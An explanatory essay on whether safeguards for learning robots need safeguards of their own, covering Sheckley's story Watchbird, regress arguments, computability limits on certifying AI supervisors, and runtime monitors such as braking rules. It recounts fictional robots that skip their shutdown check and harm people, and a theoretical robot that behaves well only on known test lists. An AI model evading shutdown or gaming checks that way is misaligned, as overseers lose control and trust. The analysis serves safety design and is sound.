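# Do protector robots need protectors of their own? The regress problem in robot security

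## What does the question ask, and where does it come from?

The regress problem in robot security concerns robots that keep learning after their release. Such a robot can drift into behaviour its makers never intended, so engineers add a safeguard. If the safeguard must also learn, it seems to need a safeguard of its own, which would need another, without end. This argument, the protection regress, goes back at least to a Roman satire, where much the same question comes up about the guards a husband sets over his wife. Robert Sheckley laid out the whole problem for machines in his short story *Watchbird* (1953).

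In the story, seven American manufacturers build flying robots that prevent murder. A watchbird detects the brain waves and gland secretions that precede a killing, dives, and knocks the attacker down with an electric shock. Some murderers give off no such signs, and without learning circuits the watchbirds would stop only an estimated 70 per cent of murders. One manufacturer, Gelsen, objects to the learning circuits at the planning meeting, but gives way when the government's representative reminds him of the 70 per cent figure.

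The watchbirds' circuits direct them to stop murder, defined as an act of violence by one living organism that consists of "breaking, mangling, maltreating or otherwise stopping the functions" of another. They must also find murderers who lack the usual signs, using any data that fit the definition, and each watchbird sends what it learns to all the others. Because the definition is loose and the search is open-ended, they quickly come to count more acts as murder. One watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker. Others stop an execution, then hunters and fishermen. One drives a surgeon away from the operating table, and the patient dies. After technicians switch some of the watchbirds off, the rest class themselves as living organisms and stop returning for the weekly check, the only time anyone could switch them off. Eventually they class the Earth as a living organism too, so farmers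 cannot plough.

Gelsen's chief engineer, Macintyre, concludes that they should have qualified the conditions. Gelsen answers that they would first have to know exactly what murder is, and that if they knew that, they would not need watchbirds. Engineers call the missing definition a specification, an exact statement of what counts as safe that a safeguard checks against. The manufacturers have no time to write one. Instead they build Hawks, armoured robots that learn faster than watchbirds and hunt them down. In their hurry they leave out any restricting circuit, and they reject remote control as too slow. Gelsen tells Macintyre that "you'd better design something to hunt down the Hawks". The story ends just after a Hawk discovers that there are other kinds of living organism to kill.

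The story gets the structure of the problem right, though it is not evidence of how often such things happen. Two details deserve more attention than the ending. First, nobody tampers with the watchbirds, and their parts wear out only late in the story, so nearly all the damage comes from learning that works as designed. Second, a watchbird that did not learn was available from the start, but the manufacturers rejected it for the sake of the other 30 per cent.

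### Robots that go on learning

A learning robot is one whose behaviour keeps changing with data or experience, whether it learns on board or its maker sends it retrained models. Most robots do not yet do this. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* that most humanoid robots still run on a policy (the program that turns sensor readings into movements) that developers train in advance and then freeze. They expect this to change, because a frozen policy gets worse as homes fill with new objects, users want new tasks, joints wear and sensors lose their calibration.

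Nguyen and colleagues set a strict test for what they call self-evolution. The update must come from the robot's own experience or from people's feedback on it, it must last, and the robot must be able to start the change itself. Who starts the change matters little for the regress, because whoever has to keep the robot safe must deal with its new behavior even if a server sent the update. Their distinction between two loops is more useful here. The robot acts under a fixed policy in a fast loop lasting milliseconds to seconds, while experience changes that policy in a slow loop lasting hours to months.

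The watchbirds' network has a fairly close counterpart today. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an experiment in which up to 96 real robots pooled recordings of their work, and the whole fleet received a shared policy trained on those recordings. The policy learned to imitate the successful runs. To decide which parts of those runs to emphasize, the software took the last few seconds before a failure, searched for similar moments in successful runs, and gave those moments extra weight in training. On a multi-stage phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, measured over 120 trials on robots that had taken no part in the training.

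People still label every run in that experiment as a success or a failure and reset the scene afterwards. The watchbirds had no such labels and extended their own definition of murder. The labels add little safety, though, because they record only whether the phone ended up packed, not whether the robot's way of packing it would have hurt a bystander.

### What a protector does, and against what

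A protector is any device, program or robot whose job is to keep another robot's behaviour within set bounds. People tend to conflate two jobs that protectors do. The first is to keep people safe from the robot, as a speed limiter does regardless of why the robot is going too fast. The second is to keep the robot itself from being corrupted, for instance by false training data, a bad update or an intruder. The safety job belongs mainly to the fast loop, where a protector can check movements as they happen. Protection against corruption belongs mainly to the slow loop, where a protector can check what goes into the robot's learning. A device may do one job well and the other not at all. For example, a speed limiter can hold a hijacked robot to walking pace while the hijacker still controls it.

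Three dangers call for a protector, and they behave so differently that a good record against one is poor evidence about the others.

Robots can break down even if they don't learn and nobody attacks them. Motors fail, cables work loose, and programs crash. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that during the run with 96 robots, a local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, although the resulting stoppages took up only 1.3 per cent of the robots' time. With enough robots, engineers can measure how often such faults occur and plan around them.

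The watchbirds fail through drift, in which learning leads a robot to act outside its intended limits even though every part works. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, cites work by Shao and colleagues that found four ways self-evolving agents lose safety. Their parameters shift, their memories accumulate, their tools become corrupted, or their working routines degrade. For example, further training on an agent's own output lowers the rate at which it refuses unsafe requests. Drift can also defeat a safeguard that is unchanged and still works, because the robot it was designed for has changed. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that an updated controller may exceed the assumptions behind a safety guard, and that a revised reset routine may no longer return the robot to a safe starting position.

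An attack differs from both because someone is deliberately looking for a weakness. Vint Cerf notes in the column *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?* that small changes to the markings on a car or a road sign can defeat image recognition. The failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to this risk, since an attacker can cause the rare failures on purpose. The attacker may also target the protector first.

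### From Juvenal to a chain of robots

The famous question comes from Juvenal's sixth *Satire*, written in the late first or early second century. When friends advise a husband to bolt his wife in, the poet asks who will watch the watchmen, and adds that the wife plans ahead and begins with them. In a longer version of the passage, which the Oxford undergraduate E. O. Winstedt found in a manuscript in 1899, the guards keep quiet in return for the woman's favours. Scholars still dispute whether Juvenal wrote these lines. Whoever wrote them, the guards fail because they are subverted and collude with her, so more alert guards would not help. By contrast, Glaucon in Plato's *Republic* calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

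Jan Willem Wieland shows in *Proto-Regress Argument Schemas* that Juvenal's question contains two arguments with different conclusions. The first is that if every unreliable person has a guardian, and every guardian is unreliable, there must be infinitely many guardians. But the number of guardians is finite (Wieland supposes 19 in the whole world), so at least one unreliable person has none. The second is that if hiring a guardian protects someone only once that guardian is guarded too, there is always another guardian to guard first, so hiring guardians never gets anyone guarded.

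The conclusion of the argument from numbers, that some guard is unguarded, is tolerable. If the argument from order were right, every protector would be useless. But that argument depends entirely on the claim that a protector must be secured first, before it can protect anything. Whether this is true depends on how the protector is built, and many protectors do work before anyone has secured them.

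Applied to robots, the regress needs three premises:

1. Every learning robot needs a protector.
2. An adequate protector must itself learn.
3. No protector can vouch for itself, either alone or in a circle with others.

A learning protector can break down, drift or be attacked just as the robot can, so for this purpose it counts as another learning robot. It therefore needs its own protector, which must also learn and so needs a protector too. Premise 3 rules out reusing an earlier member of the chain, so each protector must be new and the chain never ends.

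The regress argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the endless chain has to reject a premise. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) contains a theorem that any network of one-way arrows has a starting point with no arrow into it, a loop, or an endless path. Here, each arrow runs from a protector to whatever it protects. If the network had none of the three, some path through distinct protectors would be the longest, because no path is endless. The first protector on that path would itself have a protector, because there are no starting points. If that further protector were already on the path, there would be a loop. If it were not, adding it would make a longer path. Both cases contradict the assumptions.

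Premise 1 has exceptions, such as a robot too weak to hurt anyone and connected to nothing, but people don't worry about those robots. Premise 3 has some mathematical support. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) offers a proof that adding more levels of AI supervisors never produces a level that an algorithm can certify.

Premise 2 needs the most scrutiny. The argument for it is that a fixed protector, meaning one whose rules do not change with experience, falls behind a robot that keeps changing. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni make a similar argument for what they call AI Guardians. They argue that oversight must come at least partly from other AI systems because learning systems stray from their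 programmers' guidelines, are opaque even to the people who wrote them, and change too quickly for humans to follow in real time. Their examples include an auditor for medical decision systems and a monitor in a self-driving car. The car might learn from human drivers that everyone breaks the speed limit, and the monitor would stop it from doing the same. Cerf similarly wonders about "watcher networks", separate neural networks trained to warn when another network has probably made a mistake. A watcher network is a learning protector, meaning one that was trained or goes on learning, and so shares some weaknesses of the robot it guards.

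Yet Etzioni and Etzioni also supply the best short argument against premise 2. They write that a guardian must be capable enough that the system it oversees cannot outwit or bypass it, but need not be more intelligent than that system. Their example is a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects, is quite reliable, and lets a person cut the power by hand.

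A circuit breaker responds only to electric current, which is easy to measure and has a limit that electricians agree on. A car's speed is similar, but "murder" is not, and neither are the owner's moral preferences, which another of the Etzionis' guardians, the "ethics bot", would infer from records of the owner's past behaviour. A guardian as simple as a breaker could end the regress, but the ethics bot would be a learning protector with the usual weaknesses, which could restart it. Simple protectors can also do harm. The Etzionis mention drivers' complaints about automatic emergency brakes that stop the car for no reason and endanger the traffic around it. They also ask who will guard the AI Guardians, and answer that people should have the last word.

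### When an endless chain is a defect

Some endless chains are harmless, such as the whole numbers, each of which has a successor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* illustrates the troubling kind with borrowed sugar. Anne borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on for ever. Every lender is also a borrower, so Anne has a bag of sugar that nobody originally supplied.

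Safety resembles the sugar if a robot is safe only because its protector is sound, the protector is sound only because the next one is, and no protector contributes anything else. The same entry describes an even closer match, a thought experiment by the philosopher Graham Priest. In an endless row of objects, each is active exactly when its neighbour on one side is active. Either all of them are active or none is, and nothing in the row determines which. Protectors that depended on each other in this way could all be sound or all be unsound, and adding another would not help anyone find out which.

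The chain is harmless if each level adds something of its own. In *Finite Minds*, David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg (2017) worked out the mathematics for chains of reasons in which each reason makes the next claim more probable without proving it. They found that more distant reasons matter less, so a person can stop after a few and know how much accuracy they lose. The chapter is part of *Fading Foundations* (2017), which presents the theory as general enough to apply outside the study of knowledge.

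Carried over to protectors, it runs as follows. Let *a* be the probability that a machine behaves properly when its protector works, and *b* the probability that it behaves properly when its protector has failed. If the protector works with probability *p*, the robot behaves properly with probability

*b* + (*a* − *b*) × *p*.

The protector's own *p* depends on the next protector by the same formula, and so on up the chain. After *n* protectors, any uncertainty about the last one is multiplied by (*a* − *b*)ⁿ in its effect on the robot. If *a* − *b* is small, this factor shrinks very fast as *n* grows.

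The figures in the table are invented. Each entry gives the lowest and highest probability that the robot behaves properly if nothing is known about the last protector in the chain. In both columns, a machine behaves properly 99 per cent of the time when its protector works. When the protector has failed, the machine behaves properly 90 per cent of the time in the middle column and never in the right-hand column.

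| Protectors in the chain | Each level adds something (*b* = 0.90) | Each level depends wholly on the next (*b* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 to 0.990 | 0 to 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.981 to 0.989 | 0 to 0.980 |
| 3 | 0.988 to 0.989 | 0 to 0.970 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0 to 0.904 |

In the middle column, two or three protectors are enough. In the right-hand column, extra protectors never raise the lower figure, and they reduce the upper one because each is one more thing that has to work. When *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the result is Priest's row of objects, and the range stays at 0 to 1 however long the chain grows.

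Whether the regress does damage therefore depends on the size of *b*, which is hard to estimate. Measuring it means observing how the robot behaves while its protector is down, which could hurt someone. The estimate also has to cover common-cause failure, in which one event or shared flaw disables the robot and its protector together. Such a flaw pulls *b* towards zero, and a test that switches off a healthy robot's protector will miss it. Attackers make *b* even harder to estimate, because someone who disables the protector will often be interfering with the robot at the same time.

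### The exits

Any finite chain of protectors without a loop ends in one that no other protector guards. Security engineers use the term "trusted base" for the parts of a system that must be correct for the rest to be safe and that nothing else in the system checks. Most proposals for stopping the regress concern what may belong in the trusted base.

One option is a fixed protector, such as a speed limiter or a stop rule that engineers have proved correct. This assumes that an adequate protector doesn't have to learn. Another is to have protectors check one another, which assumes that a circle of protectors can provide some guarantee. A third is a short chain of protectors whose last member is tested repeatedly. That member may still fail, so this option relies on the remaining risk being small. Finally, people can stand at the end of the chain, with the power to switch the machines off and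 legal responsibility for them.

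## Can one learning machine certify another?

The strongest case for the protection regress comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot compute. In this field, a certifier must be able to take any robot's program and determine correctly, in a finite time, whether the robot will always stay within its bounds. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that no such certifier exists. Several recent papers argue from this that putting one learning machine in charge of another can never give a guarantee. Their theorems are mostly sound, but their conclusions about robots go further than the theorems support.

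### Rice's theorem

The argument in this section depends on the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. The problem is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. A programmer could then write another program that runs H on its own code, loops for ever if H predicts that it will finish, and finishes if H predicts that it will loop. H is wrong about that program either way, so H cannot exist.

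Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs do. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program. The theorem doesn't cover questions about the code itself, such as whether it is shorter than a hundred lines.

A robot arm shows why. Take any program A and any input w, and write a controller that does the following:

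1. Hold the arm still.
2. Run A on w.
3. If A finishes, swing the arm at full speed.

For any program A and input w, a few lines of code are enough to write a controller that runs A on w and swings the robot's arm if A finishes. Otherwise, the arm never moves. A certifier that could tell whether any given controller will ever swing the arm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If A searches the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture, certifying the arm as safe would amount to proving the conjecture.

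In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues similarly conclude from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in some ways that no algorithm can predict.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) points out that these results concern arbitrary programs. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but an engineer may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe, especially one written with the proof in mind. For example, if step 3 were deleted from the controller above, anyone could see that the arm would never swing.

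With a learning robot, the certifier also has to judge updates. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, model the certifier as a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed new version of a program. They prove that no gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Their proof constructs an update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. They acknowledge that this nearly restates Rice's theorem, but the construction is useful because an attacker with a copy of the gate would want to write something like it. Randomness doesn't help, because if a gate that tossed coins were wrong at most a third of the time, a computer could work out the right answer by simulating every possible sequence of tosses, so no such gate can exist.

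It is still possible to build a gate that never accepts a bad update. A gate that rejects everything does this, but one that accepts only updates with a proof it can check will also let some good ones through. It will reject other good updates because nobody has proved that they are good, but for a protector, that is a better mistake than accepting a bad one.

### Robots that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, by Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita of Jaume I University in Spain, extends the argument to machines that change themselves. By AGI Gumbau means a system that can run any program, given enough memory, and can rewrite itself without restriction. He represents the rewriting as an update rule Φ, which takes a program *x* and returns its next version, Φ(*x*). His Theorem 7 is that no algorithm can tell, for every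 *x*, whether *x* and Φ(*x*) have the same safety status, both safe or both unsafe. The theorem has two conditions:

- Programs that behave alike must have next versions that behave alike.
- The rule must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. It must also leave the silent program, which never produces any output and which Gumbau counts as unsafe, still unsafe.

Given the condition about programs that behave alike, whether a program keeps its safety status through the update depends only on what the program does. The silent program keeps its status and at least one other program does not, so the property is non-trivial and Rice's theorem applies.

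The proof counts the silent program as unsafe, although a robot that gets no commands usually stands still. The same proof works if the silent program is safe and remains safe, because its status still does not change.

The condition about programs that behave alike is a more serious limitation, because ordinary training violates it. A tiny neural network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by ½ behaves exactly like one that multiplies by 1 twice. But the same training step changes their behaviour by different amounts, because the step depends on the numbers inside the network as well as on its output. Many update rules that violate the condition are just as unpredictable, but Theorem 7 doesn't show that any particular kind of training is among them.

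Gumbau then draws a stronger conclusion in Corollary 4, that no algorithm can decide whether a program's next version will be safe, even if the current one is known to be, and that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it does. The first claim doesn't follow from Theorem 7, which covers all programs, not just safe ones. It is also false for the paper's own example. There, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the update deletes every answer except one. This update makes every safe program unsafe, so a checker that always predicts "unsafe" is always right.

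A different example avoids this problem. Suppose "safe" means harmless on the first day, and each new version does on its first day what the old version would have done on its second. A program could be harmless on day one, then on day two run an arbitrary calculation and swing the robot's arm if the calculation finishes. Someone who knows that the program is harmless on day one still has no general way to tell whether the next version is safe.

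The second half of the corollary is too strong, whichever example is used to support it. A robot could learn something new every night forever while all its motor commands pass through a speed limiter that no update can alter. Its behaviour would never settle, yet every version would obey the speed limit, and one proof would cover them all. Gumbau more or less concedes this later in the paper, noting that Theorem 7 may not apply if a system can make only a small, fixed set of changes to itself. He counts the lost capacity for self-improvement as a drawback, though it may be a minor one for a warehouse robot.

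In Theorem 8, Gumbau models the regress as a tower of systems, each of which supervises the one below and can run any program and rewrite itself. Nobody supervises the system at the top of a finite tower, and by Theorem 7 no algorithm can establish in advance that it will keep supervising correctly. Every certificate the tower issues about the robot at the bottom depends on that uncertified system. An infinite tower doesn't help, because no algorithm can certify any of its levels.

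Theorem 8 assumes that every supervisor modifies itself. Gumbau argues that a supervisor must be able to run any program, since otherwise it couldn't represent everything the robot might do, but he gives no reason why it must also rewrite itself. The two abilities are separate, since an ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory without changing its own software. A supervisor with fixed rules therefore falls outside the theorem. It still can't correctly judge every possible robot, because Rice's theorem applies to it, but its makers can examine its rules once and the result stays valid as long as the rules don't change. Theorem 8 is therefore not evidence for the regress argument's premise that an adequate protector must learn, because it assumes that premise.

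Gumbau adds that none of this shows that self-modifying systems are unsafe. A robot might stay safe through every update, but people have no general method for establishing this beforehand.

### Too weak to see, or too strong to certify

Gumbau argues for powerful supervisors by posing a dilemma. A supervisor simple enough to certify has blind spots, and some change in the robot will cause harm that the supervisor cannot detect. To have no blind spots, a supervisor must be at least as expressive as the robot, so it cannot be certified either. He writes that "weak enough to be decidable means too weak to see the violation". He applies the dilemma to scalable oversight, a family of proposals in which people use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems stronger than the people or tools overseeing them. He concludes that no point between the two extremes is safe.

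In Theorem 9, he proves that weak supervisors have blind spots. At each stage, the checker observes the robot in a finite list of situations and passes it if it behaves properly in all of them. Someone who knows the lists can build a robot that looks up whether its present situation is on the current list, behaves properly if it is, and misbehaves if it isn't. When the list grows, the next version of the robot behaves properly in the new situations too. The robot therefore passes every check but is unsafe at every stage.

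The theorem is right about checkers of this kind, and it should worry anyone who plans to approve robot updates with a published set of tests. However, it applies only if the lists of tests are predictable. Gumbau's robot misbehaves in every situation not on the list, so a single surprise test would expose it, although a robot that misbehaved only in a few rare situations would probably pass. More importantly, the theorem covers only checkers that sample behaviour. A checker that reads the code could find the line that looks up the list.

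Reading a program's code can also establish what it will do in infinitely many situations. Melo and colleagues give the example of a program that outputs its confidence that a picture shows a cat. The raw number might fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so the designer adds a final step that forces it into that range. A very simple checker, far weaker than the program itself, can confirm that the step is there, which proves that no picture will produce a confidence outside the range. The checker cannot check whether the picture does show a cat. Gumbau's dilemma is therefore convincing for properties like "never harms anyone", which nobody knows how to enforce in a final step, but much less so for a limit on speed or force.

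Repeated updates create a further problem for any checker with limited computing power. Moser and colleagues show that a checker can work perfectly if its score takes a bounded amount of computing and there are finitely many candidates, because it can try them all. But they also construct a series of updates in which this bounded score rises every time while the true quality falls every time, so a robot could get steadily worse while passing every check. They have checked their three main theorems in the proof assistant Lean, but not this construction. The construction proves only that such drift can happen. How often it happens in practice depends on how closely the score tracks what people care about.

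Checking takes time as well. Gumbau points out that if a robot starts using a new version before the check has finished, it acts without a certificate. Making the robot wait solves this, and is easy if the maker sends out a retrained model every month but hard if the robot adjusts itself while working.

### Regresses without Rice's theorem

Gumbau presents Theorem 8 as a formal version of an older idea, the verifier regress. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) starts from the fact that checkers make mistakes. Trust in a mathematical proof can't be stronger than trust in whoever or whatever checked it, so someone has to check the checker, and so on. Having a checker verify itself doesn't solve the problem, because the same error that spoils its other work might lead it to report that it is correct. In practice the chain usually ends with a single human, whose inner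 workings nobody can verify.

This argument applies more widely than Theorem 8, since even a fixed protector with ten lines of code may contain a bug or run on a faulty chip, but its conclusion is much weaker. Yampolskiy claims only that nobody can be 100 per cent certain, and he expects further checking to give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". That is optimistic, because adding more copies of a checker with the same bug gives no extra assurance.

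Yampolskiy then argues that AI can't be verified because an AI can serve as a verifier, and verifiers can't be verified. The same argument would rule out verifying a pocket calculator, so it doesn't show that learning protectors are worse than fixed ones. A reason to think they are worse would have to come from something specific to learning.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, finds a regress in what supervisors can perceive. Any agent has to react in the same way to situations it can't tell apart. If a robot's distance sensor gives the same reading for a crouching child and a suitcase, no software that works from that reading alone can treat the two differently. To certify that a protector perceives enough, an evaluator would have to notice distinctions that the protector misses, and then someone would have to certify the evaluator.

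This chain need not be infinite. If there are only finitely many situations, there is a finest possible way of sorting them, and a chain of ever sharper evaluators reaches it after finitely many steps. For Mahran, the problem is that nobody can establish that any evaluator has reached that point.

Certifying a supervisor is no easier for a machine than certifying the machine is for its supervisor. By testing its supervisor, a machine can find out that the supervisor misses something the machine perceives. But it can't confirm that a supervisor with sharper perception is good enough. Even if the supervisor shows that it can distinguish two situations that look identical to the machine, the machine can't judge whether the supervisor's answers about them are right. This is a problem for any plan in which a robot vouches for its own protector.

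Mahran's results mostly concern evaluators that see only behaviour, but engineers can examine more than that. Mahran accepts that an observer who could read another agent's perceptions exactly would learn what it misses as well as what it notices. Design documents and some measurements come close to providing this knowledge for a speed limiter with one sensor. A speed limiter also needs to distinguish only between too fast and not too fast, so engineers can judge whether it is adequate without finding the sharpest possible evaluator. Nobody can yet read perceptions this way in a large neural network that recognises people, so Mahran's regress largely applies to it.

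In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that any finite system sometimes fails under load, so it needs a monitor to detect when its processing has gone wrong. If the monitor works by reasoning, it relies on the same capacity that may have failed. It would need a second monitor to check its reasoning, and the second would need a third. Sarma concludes that only an interrupt outside the reasoning loop can stop this regress. The interrupt must respond directly when the system crosses a boundary, without weighing costs and benefits, and it must halt the process instead of adjusting it. The paper compares this to the reflex that pulls a hand from a hot stove, and to a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer if the software fails to reset the timer regularly.

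The recommendation is good, but the argument for it is incomplete. A monitor on a separate computer, with its own power supply and sensors, can reason without using the capacity that has failed. A watchdog timer is protected because it is separate from the software and simple enough to test thoroughly. Leaving out reasoning matters mainly because it helps keep the circuit simple. An interrupt can also break, and it responds only to the conditions its trigger covers. For example, a watchdog will not trigger if a program resets the timer on schedule while driving a robot into someone's legs.

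Sarma is mainly concerned with whether AI systems can be real agents that answer to norms, and for that purpose dismisses safety filters as "external management, not internal governance". That objection doesn't matter here, because a person standing next to a robot needs it to stop, whether or not it does so for reasons of its own.

### Machines that halt

If the trouble comes from arbitrary programs, one response is to avoid building them. Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems only from parts with proved properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. They would also require every system to provably halt, because a judge can't assess an output that never arrives.

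An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each input, so it always halts. If its input is *L* bits long, someone could in principle run it on all 2^*L* possible inputs and judge every output. As Melo and colleagues note, a computer can therefore determine whether the network is safe, though the answer may be no. The method is infeasible in practice, because an input of 300 bits has more possible values than the observable universe has atoms, and one camera image has millions of bits. Melo and colleagues also describe a regress in which checking one finite computer takes a much larger computer, which would need a still larger one to check it.

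Gumbau replies that restricting AI to finite, halting machines doesn't remove the difficulty. The question is decidable for any particular finite machine, although in the worst case answering it takes an impractical amount of computing. But it is undecidable for all finite machines together, which follows from Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau thinks a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee that covers all finite machines, because nobody knows which machine it will become next.

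The reply is mathematically correct that no one algorithm can certify every finite machine, but Melo and colleagues don't propose one. A real robot has a fixed amount of memory, and if its maker holds back each update until someone has checked it, each check concerns one machine. Gumbau's point about impractical amounts of computing is the stronger objection, since nobody can check even one large network exhaustively.

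Melo and colleagues avoid this problem by filtering the network's outputs instead of verifying the network. A judge program checks each output, and if it doesn't approve, the system substitutes a harmless output that is certain to pass the check. For the robot arm, the filter sits between the controller and the motor. It doesn't need to determine whether program A will ever finish, because it can block the full-speed command if it arrives. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, which rules out predicting what every controller will do, because the filter checks each command only after the controller has issued it.

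Robots are harder to certify than single outputs because they run in a loop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the same work, that a network that always halts may become part of an agent that doesn't, once a program keeps feeding it new inputs. A judge that assesses one output at a time also can't guarantee anything about a whole sequence. For example, a robot could push a box towards the edge of a shelf one centimetre at a time, and each push would look harmless. To prevent endless running, Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest allowing only about 32 final states, so that human specialists can examine every one.

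For a robot, those specialists would have to look beyond the software. A robot can still be dangerous after its program halts, because its arm may be holding a heavy load above someone's head when the counter runs out. The filter also depends on people's judgement, since it is only as good as the judge program someone writes for it. Melo and colleagues assume that this program already exists, and they name writing it as the main difficulty in practice.

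## How can a fixed protector restrain a robot it does not understand?

The main way out of the protection regress is to leave the learning robot uncertified and check only the commands sent to its motors. Engineers call this runtime enforcement. A protector sits between the learned controller and the motors, compares each command with a fixed rule just before it takes effect, and blocks or replaces any command that would break the rule. The output filter that Melo and colleagues propose works this way. Runtime enforcement is also ordinary practice in robotics. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) reports that engineers of safety-critical systems rarely trust a learned controller unconditionally.

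### The reference monitor

The idea is older than learning robots. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the findings of an expert panel on how to do this safely. The panel worried most about a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who could write and run any program. Vetting every such program was hopeless, so the panel recommended a reference monitor. This is a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. It has three requirements:

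- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every request goes through it.
- It is small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely.

Anderson gives the example of a Honeywell computer that failed all three requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check whenever it handled input and output for the user. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor wouldn't have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to check completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

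The size requirement matters because attacking a system is a poor way to show that it is secure. Hired attackers can show that a system has a flaw, but Anderson argues that if they find none, the only conclusion is that nobody knows how secure it is. Complete analysis can give a better answer, but only for something small.

A robot's monitor has to sit on the only route to the motors. If the learned controller can also reach them through a maintenance port, the monitor cannot block commands sent that way. The monitor must also be small enough to verify. A neural network with billions of parameters is too large, but a rule that compares two numbers can be small enough, although engineers still have to prove its code correct and protect it from tampering.

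A monitor can meet all three requirements without understanding the programs it checks or being as capable as they are. Anderson's panel assumed that the programs could be anything, which is also the safest assumption about a robot that learns.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond any monitor. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which ones, for monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far. It has no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done instead. It can therefore enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

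1. Each run of the program either obeys or breaks the rule on its own, without comparison to other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing later in the run can put it right.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Informally, they are rules that some bad thing never happens.

A monitor can enforce the rule "Never send a drive command while the arm is out" without any information about what the robot's controller is trying to achieve. It needs only one bit of memory, which records whether the arm is in or out. While the arm is in, the monitor lets drive commands through. When it passes a command to extend the arm, it changes the bit and blocks every drive command until the arm is back in.

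A monitor that can only stop a robot cannot enforce the rule "If a patient asks for water, the robot eventually brings it." However long the robot delays, it might still bring the water, so the rule is never definitely broken. Stopping the robot would only guarantee that the water never arrives. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except provide the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it. Monitors that can insert actions of their own can enforce a wider range of rules, but to enforce the water rule, a monitor would have to be able to fetch water, which would make it a second robot.

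If the robot must bring the water within ten minutes, the rule is a safety property, because a violation then occurs at a definite moment. But a monitor can't enforce the rule by stopping the robot, since the deadline would still pass. Schneider concludes that a rule must be a safety property to be enforceable, but that this is not sufficient, because the monitor must also be able to prevent the step that breaks the rule.

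Momentum causes the same difficulty for the rule "never hit a wall". A monitor can block a command to drive forward, but a moving robot keeps rolling. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that implies the original one, in this case by making the robot brake early. Schneider warns that stricter rules also forbid some harmless behaviour, and the strictest possible rule forbids everything.

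### A braking rule

Suppose a wheeled robot moves at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second. There is a delay of 0.1 seconds before its brakes act, and they then slow it by 2 metres per second every second. For speed *v*, delay *t* and braking rate *b*, the distance it needs to stop is

*vt* + *v*² / 2*b* = 1.5 × 0.1 + 1.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.15 + 0.56 = 0.71 metres.

The robot travels 0.15 metres before the brakes act and another 0.56 metres while they slow it down, so it needs 0.71 metres to stop. The protector brakes when the free space ahead falls to that distance, whatever the learned controller proposes. A real protector would add a margin, and it could recalculate the distance as the speed changes. At 0.2 metres per second the robot needs only 3 centimetres to stop, so it could still creep up to a charging dock.

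The protector can let any command through while the free space is greater than the robot's stopping distance, because the robot can still stop in time. When the two are equal, the protector brakes and the robot stops in the space it has left.

That argument doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its commands, so it covers the original controller, a retrained one, and one installed by an intruder, as long as the intruder can't reach the protector. If a bad update made the robot drive at every wall, the protector would brake each time, and the robot would be useless but would not hit anything. The robot's maker can replace the controller without retraining the protector or repeating the proof. The maker has to recheck the numbers only when something physical changes, such as the tyres, the load or the top speed.

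The premise that an adequate protector must learn is therefore false for this rule. The robot can rewrite its controller in any way, and the rule limits only what the robot can do near a wall.

The argument does make assumptions about the robot's body and surroundings:

- The distance readings are true, and the obstacle is not moving towards the robot.
- The brakes work.
- The robot really does slow by at least 2 metres per second every second, on this floor and with this load.
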